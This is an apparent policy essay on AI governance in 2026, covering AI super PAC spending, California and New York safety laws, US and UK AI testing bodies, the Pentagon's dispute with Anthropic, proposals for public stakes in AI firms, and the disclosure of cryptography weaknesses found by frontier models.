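By late June, AI groups had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, according to Fortune (2026). Groups that favour safety rules spent nearly $28 million of this, and the industry's side spent $22 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June. In July, Public First Action announced $15 million for a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Politico also counted $10.7 million in spending by groups backed by Meta and Google on ten races for the California legislature.

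The two sides opposed each other directly in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Leading the Future spent well over $1 million against him, while Public First Action supported him. He lost the primary.

An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won, as had every Public First Action candidate except Bores. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the groups' money helped, because campaign groups like to back favourites. If each of the 26 had a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 would be expected to win.

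Campaign money can also influence AI law without changing an election result. A state legislator who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores might decide not to write a bill like his, and election statistics would not capture that effect.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concludes that AI decided few contests, but that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before the election, although President Trump would still have to sign it. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

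The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It has little chance of becoming law while Trump can veto it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. This ban is close to the speed limit that Amodei proposed.

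### Why agreement does not prove influence

If Congress banned self-improving AI, the law would match something Amodei asked for in November 2026. Anthropic would not deserve all the credit, because Sanders and Casar had introduced a broader ban two months earlier. The state laws, too, may not be due to the companies' positions alone.

A company and a governor may agree because they have the same information or interests. SB 53 drew on the report that Newsom had commissioned, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out, so California might have passed a transparency law even if Anthropic had stayed silent. Newsom also had reason to protect tax revenue and jobs even without lobbying. Legislation can also shape a company's position, since a company that expects a bill to pass may endorse it to look cooperative.

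When a law matches a company's position, that is only weak evidence that the company's lobbying decided the law's content. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that lobbying was decisive. If it was, there is a 90% chance that the law would match the company's position. If it wasn't, there is still a 60% chance, because others wanted much the same law. After seeing a match, the chance that lobbying was decisive is (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 60%, up from 50%.

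Suppose a records request turns up an email in which the company proposed the exact deletion a week before it appeared in the bill. If such an email is 20 times as likely when the lobbying was decisive as when it was not, the chance that the lobbying was decisive rises from 60% to about 97%. Dated drafts, meeting calendars and proposed amendments are therefore much better evidence than a list of who supported what.

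The public evidence on OpenAI's influence over the state laws is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI "successfully influenced" the California and New York laws. Lehane told Politico that his team had particular success through the two governors, and his opponent Calvin agrees that OpenAI weakened both laws. Their agreement is some evidence of influence, but both have a reason to overstate it, since a lobbyist benefits from seeming effective and a campaigner from having a powerful enemy. Newsom's spokesperson denied that anyone had "an outsized seat at this table".

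Sources told Transformer that Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act went further than the state's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had been seeking (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*). During the negotiations, the group had even preferred some of the original wording to California's. Either other companies were pushing harder, or the governor wanted a weaker law than some of the lobbyists did.

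Even the order of events can be hard to establish. Cooley lists whistleblower protection among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed from the RAISE Act, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had already removed it. If MultiState is right, the governor's rewrite did not remove the protection, and a search for the company responsible would start with the legislature.

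The best evidence of influence is what lawmakers took out of SB 53, because the committee's own analysis attributes those cuts to the opposition's concerns. The analysis does not identify which opponent asked for which change. A law requiring lobbyists to publish the amendments they propose would show this, and it would apply equally to AI companies and to the groups that campaign against them.

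## Is government able and willing to take its share?

Neither the American nor the British government is ready to do what the developers ask of it. The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves, and its testing centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director. Britain has spent far more and built a respected institute, but the institute has no legal right to examine a model. Governments also buy AI, promote it and may soon own shares in it, and each role gives them goals other than safety.

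### Companies ask for limits and the White House declines

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and the White House each took positions normally expected of the other. Anthropic wanted government to be able to block training, and OpenAI wanted developers to prove their safeguards before passing each capability limit. President Trump offered a voluntary accord. He vowed not to "stifle" AI on the day he signed it, and Basu sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. The accord leaves room for something stricter by mentioning future "laws or regulations". But in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. It has since agreed dates with them for hiring auditors, but there is no penalty for missing one.

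Government has respectable reasons for this reluctance, such as the fear of helping China. A less respectable reason is that an official who approves a model shares the blame if it causes a disaster.

Trump's approach is only "outwardly hands-off", as ABC News puts it. His administration restricted access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer, and its task force has ordered developers to report incidents. It has avoided only a standing duty to examine every frontier model before release. Without that duty, officials can intervene when they choose, and nobody can hold them to account for a model they never examined.

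### Testing frontier models on $10 million a year

CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's order that agencies stop saying "AI". Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that rate, the center's whole budget would pay for about 25 entry-level staff and leave nothing for computers.

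If five developers each released a major model every three months, the centre would have 20 models a year to test and $500,000 for each, assuming it did nothing else. The true number of models may be higher. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. At that pace Google alone would release about 30 a year, though some would be cheaper variants that need less testing.

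Half a million dollars might pay a small team to run known tests on one model, but it would not pay for inventing new tests, which is harder. Khan points out that there is still no accepted way to measure loss of control or self-improvement. The centre had still completed more than 40 evaluations by May, a respectable number for such a small body. It no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the later ones are.

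The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned three months after his selection. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, now runs both. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise. That seems right, and a third search for a director would be a good start.

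Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. A tester needs political support to get developers' attention, but its findings are worth less if a politician can edit them. A rule that the centre must publish every evaluation within a fixed time, with dangerous details removed, would let it keep the support while making interference easier to notice. The Associated Press compares the centre with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the results and uses them to set national standards.

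The government as a whole can do more than the centre's budget suggests. OpenAI argues that the government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers. The NSA, which sets the standard for the executive order's hacking tests, has ample secure facilities. Khan accepts that the government has these assets, but finds that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use them on AI models do not exist in usable form.

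Suppose a government chemist knows which step in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail at. The person testing Kestrel needs to know whether it helps with that step. A tester without a clearance cannot ask the chemist, and even a cleared tester cannot tell an uncleared engineer at Kestrel's developer which answer to block. The government could fix this by clearing some of the developer's engineers or by writing filters that the developer installs without seeing the reasons for them, but not by hiring more testers.

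Congress has begun to address the centre's funding. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A permanent legal basis would make the centre harder for a president to abolish. But authorising funding only permits Congress to provide it, which takes a separate law.

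Khan warns that Congress could displace state AI laws before the centre is able to do its new work. California's reporting duties would then end at once, but their federal replacement would be delayed for years by a lack of tests and staff. Congress could avoid this gap by letting the state laws lapse only after the federal system is running.

### Britain's institute and its missing powers

Britain's problem is mostly a lack of legislation. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, and the government repeated the promise that year. The government has not introduced that legislation, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026). A 2026 crime law lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but by October they had not used this power. In January, when an MP asked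 about planned safeguards, the AI minister pointed to existing laws on matters such as data protection and to the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government has been more generous with money. In October it announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The team would do one of the jobs most countries neglect.

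But money cannot give the institute access to a model if the developer refuses. A government speaker in Parliament, quoted by Westminster Brief, praised the institute as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Reports emerged in September that Anthropic and OpenAI might withhold their new models from it. The institute had the same staff and skills as before, but its usefulness depended on whether the companies gave it access.

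A committee of MPs took up this weakness in the autumn. On 13 October it heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, then questioned the companies and the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November and identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. They touch all five of the jobs that make up responsibility:

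| Job | What the committee finds missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Deciding | Definitions of acceptable harm; controls on training and internal use; a power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Checking | A legal right of access to models; independent verification of safety claims; evidence of safety before release |
| Paying | Liability and ways for victims to get redress |
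| Responding | Compulsory incident reports |
| Answering to the public | Protection for whistleblowers |

The committee concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with "Government, accountable to Parliament", which is close to what Altman and Amodei say they want. It also raises the problem of what happens when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees. In Britain today, the developer can go ahead anyway, and Altman's and Amodei's plans treat this problem very differently from each other.

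The committee recommends closing each gap, which it thinks may require five approaches together: new rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants ministers to publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together, and to protect the institute's voluntary access and its ability to attract talent.

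The duty to prevent harm is the most interesting of these proposals. A rule that requires a particular test can be out of date by the time Parliament passes it. A general duty would still apply when models gain new abilities, much as British employers have a duty to keep workers safe whatever machines they use. But a developer could not know in advance how much care was enough. Courts and regulators would have to work that out case by case, and for the worst risks the first case might come only after a catastrophe. The duty would therefore need detailed guidance, which would bring back some of the problem of keeping rules up to date.

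These measures would have limited reach because companies based in the United States and China make most of the leading models. Parliament could forbid Kestrel's developer to sell to British hospitals until the institute had tested the model, but it could not stop the developer from training Kestrel in California, nor could it recall a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The committee is now asking for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention. Until one exists, the most useful power Parliament could give the institute is probably a right of access to models as a condition of selling them in Britain. Developers might respond by delaying the sale of new models there.

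Responsibility can also be shared badly between developers and the organisations that use their systems. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to these organisations, which are often less able to prevent harm. In the hospital accident, the contractor would then pay for a flaw that only Kestrel's developer could have found. The report also finds that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain, so a victim may not know where to complain.

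### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government is an important customer of the companies it might regulate, a relationship that led to a lawsuit in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised its position.

The government could have stopped at buying another company's model, but it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" to national security, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The last measure could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract. For example, an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude for its payroll would have had to choose between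 Claude and its Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic sued over its designation as a supply chain risk and won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

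Anthropic had also brought a separate, narrower case in Washington, as Fortune's *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* (2026) explains, and it then lost that case. In September the federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, an article sympathetic to the Pentagon, says the court accepted the Pentagon's central point that the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic was considering its options in late September, and four days after the decision it signed the White House accord.

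Both courts accept that the Pentagon can refuse to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes, which is surely right, since an army has to know that its tools will work. They disagree about the security-risk label. If a company's safety restrictions are enough to earn it that label, a developer can lose business by being careful.

If government can block releases, as some propose, it could use that power to punish developers over unrelated disputes. Suppose Kestrel's developer refuses to let the army use the model in armed drones, and a few days later a federal agency has to decide whether Kestrel is safe to sell. If the agency blocks it, outsiders will not know whether Kestrel failed its tests or the government is punishing the developer. The developer may anticipate this and drop its restrictions before the dispute begins. Government power over safety would then have made the model less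 safe, without leaving any record of the effect.

The dispute is therefore good evidence for the restraints that Anthropic wants on any agency with such a power, including published reasons and quick court review. It is weaker evidence against giving government the power at all, because officials did this harm with existing purchasing and security laws, which they will still have even if Congress passes no more AI laws. A statute that says when and on what grounds government can restrict a model might leave officials less room to improvise punishments. The Washington ruling suggests that judges may defer to officials who invoke national security, so lawmakers should not count on courts alone. Keeping the safety agency independent of the Pentagon and the White House would help more, but CAISI is becoming less independent.

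### Governments that promote AI

A government that hopes AI will make the country richer has a reason to overlook its dangers. *Guardrails for growth* cites an estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. The committee argues that people will not adopt AI they don't trust, so safety and growth go together. This is often true of ordinary products, but less so of a model that is profitable for everyone who uses it and has a small chance of helping someone make a virus.

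British public bodies have also grown closer to the companies. The October package included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The companies could contribute twice as much as the government, if the credits are valued at the companies' own list prices. This is a milder conflict of interest than a regulator being funded by the firms it regulates, because the laboratory will not evaluate the companies' models. But ministers would find it awkward to restrict a model on which their new laboratory depends.

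Matt Clifford's case is more direct. He chairs ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. Anthropic appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain ARIA's chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching his new employer. Having Clifford step aside from particular decisions would not fully address her concern, because a chair also learns about a great deal of work that he doesn't vote on.

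### Public shares in AI companies

In the United States, politicians of both parties have proposed that the public own part of the AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for 50% government ownership. It would put the shares in a national investment fund and let the federal government block company decisions that could harm Americans (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). President Trump has spoken favourably of a "partnership" in which Americans would receive pieces of the companies. Altman first suggested a public stake to him in early 2025. In the version officials discussed with companies, developers would hand over shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to every household as dividends.

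Sanders's plan would give government a share of both the profits and the decisions. The household dividend would share only the profits, so by itself it would do nothing for safety and could make matters worse.

Trump expects people who share in the success of AI to like it better, and he is probably right, but they may also be less willing to slow it down. In September, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Half of that is $700 billion, or roughly $5,400 for each of America's 130 million households. If a safety delay cut the company's value by 10%, each household would lose $540 on paper. A senator who voted for the delay would have to explain that loss to voters, who would not see the disaster it prevented.

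Government already has some of this incentive because it taxes company profits. Public shares would strengthen it and make it visible to everyone through payments into their bank accounts. An economy-wide tax that funds payments to households would spread the gains without tying anyone's income to the share price of a few developers.

David Sacks also opposes public ownership, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He said a government that controlled a central AI could watch its citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, and he compared the result to China's social credit system. Even so, he said he could almost support the Sanders plan as a "stupidity tax", because AI executives had frightened people with predictions of mass unemployment.

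Sacks's warning applies well to shares that carry control, but hardly to a small stake without votes, which would give officials no say in what a model tells people. The danger he describes also doesn't require ownership. The Pentagon owned none of Anthropic when it tried to cut the company off from military contractors. Sacks is right to fear a government that can make a developer obey, but that is an argument for legal limits on government power over AI companies, whoever owns them.

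### A joint project with America's allies

Under a more ambitious plan, governments would help build frontier models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that would eventually carry out all their frontier training. It would start with a pilot project. If that worked, governments would invest more, bring the remaining private projects into the partnership and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Access to the most advanced chips would be the main reward for joining.

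Belfield thinks such a project would be safer and more legitimate than separate efforts by large companies or single countries. One reason to agree comes from the game of Alder and Birch, who would have no customers to steal from each other inside a joint project. Another is security, because a few heavily guarded sites would be much easier to defend than the offices of five companies. Belfield reported in 2024 that no developer met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation, and only the highest levels would protect a model's weights from a foreign state.

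The plan assumes that frontier training will keep getting more expensive, until only the richest companies and states can afford it. Belfield acknowledges that better training methods would weaken the case for the plan, and something like this seems to have happened. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that such improvements have driven most of recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a strong model needs less computing than Belfield expected, rivals outside the project will find it easier to build one.

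The larger problem is that a single project that everyone joins would concentrate power. Today, if the Pentagon wants an AI for surveillance and one developer refuses, the refusal at least starts a public argument. In a single project, there might be no developer left to refuse. The same organisation would also train the model, test it and benefit from its release, with no competitor whose results could expose a mistake. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, largely because people had stopped trusting it to do both.

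Allied governments could reduce the danger if each had a real veto over how members used the model, and if an inspectorate outside the project controlled its safety tests. But the project would be "US-led" and either on American soil or dependent on American chips, and I doubt Britain or Japan could stop an American president who wanted to use the model in a war. I think governments could get the security benefits more easily by requiring companies to meet a common standard and helping them meet it. A joint project makes more sense as a shared laboratory for safety research, which would concentrate little power.

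### How the cryptography findings reached the government

Government and developers can work well together when their interests coincide. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government before the public and were withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

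By then, officials had already acted. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, which the findings do not affect. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Both companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

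| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Finding the weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Deciding what to keep secret | The companies, at least in their own announcement |
| Checking the discovery | Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing |
| Warning sensitive networks | The NSA |
| Replacing the encryption | Whoever runs each system, including the two companies |

Each party contributed what it was best placed to provide. The companies had the models, the NSA had the standing to warn the operators of secret networks, and a second government gave the public a reason to believe the claim without seeing the details. Neither company would have gained much by keeping quiet, since both rely on the same encryption as everyone else. That made cooperation far easier than it would be over a delayed release, where the company loses money and a rival gains it. The disclosure came only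 weeks after an appeals court let the Pentagon call Anthropic a security risk, so the company's dispute with the Pentagon had evidently not ended its dealings with the rest of the government.

This arrangement still has gaps. The NSA can press the operators of secret networks, but a small bank may wait years to replace its systems unless a regulator forces it to act. The two companies went to the government by choice, and a developer with worse judgement could have published the method or sold it. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have used the weaknesses it had a duty to help fix. Nothing suggests that it delayed its warning for that reason, but a law on such discoveries should name a civilian agency that developers must tell at the same time as the NSA, and set a deadline for telling the owners of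 vulnerable systems.
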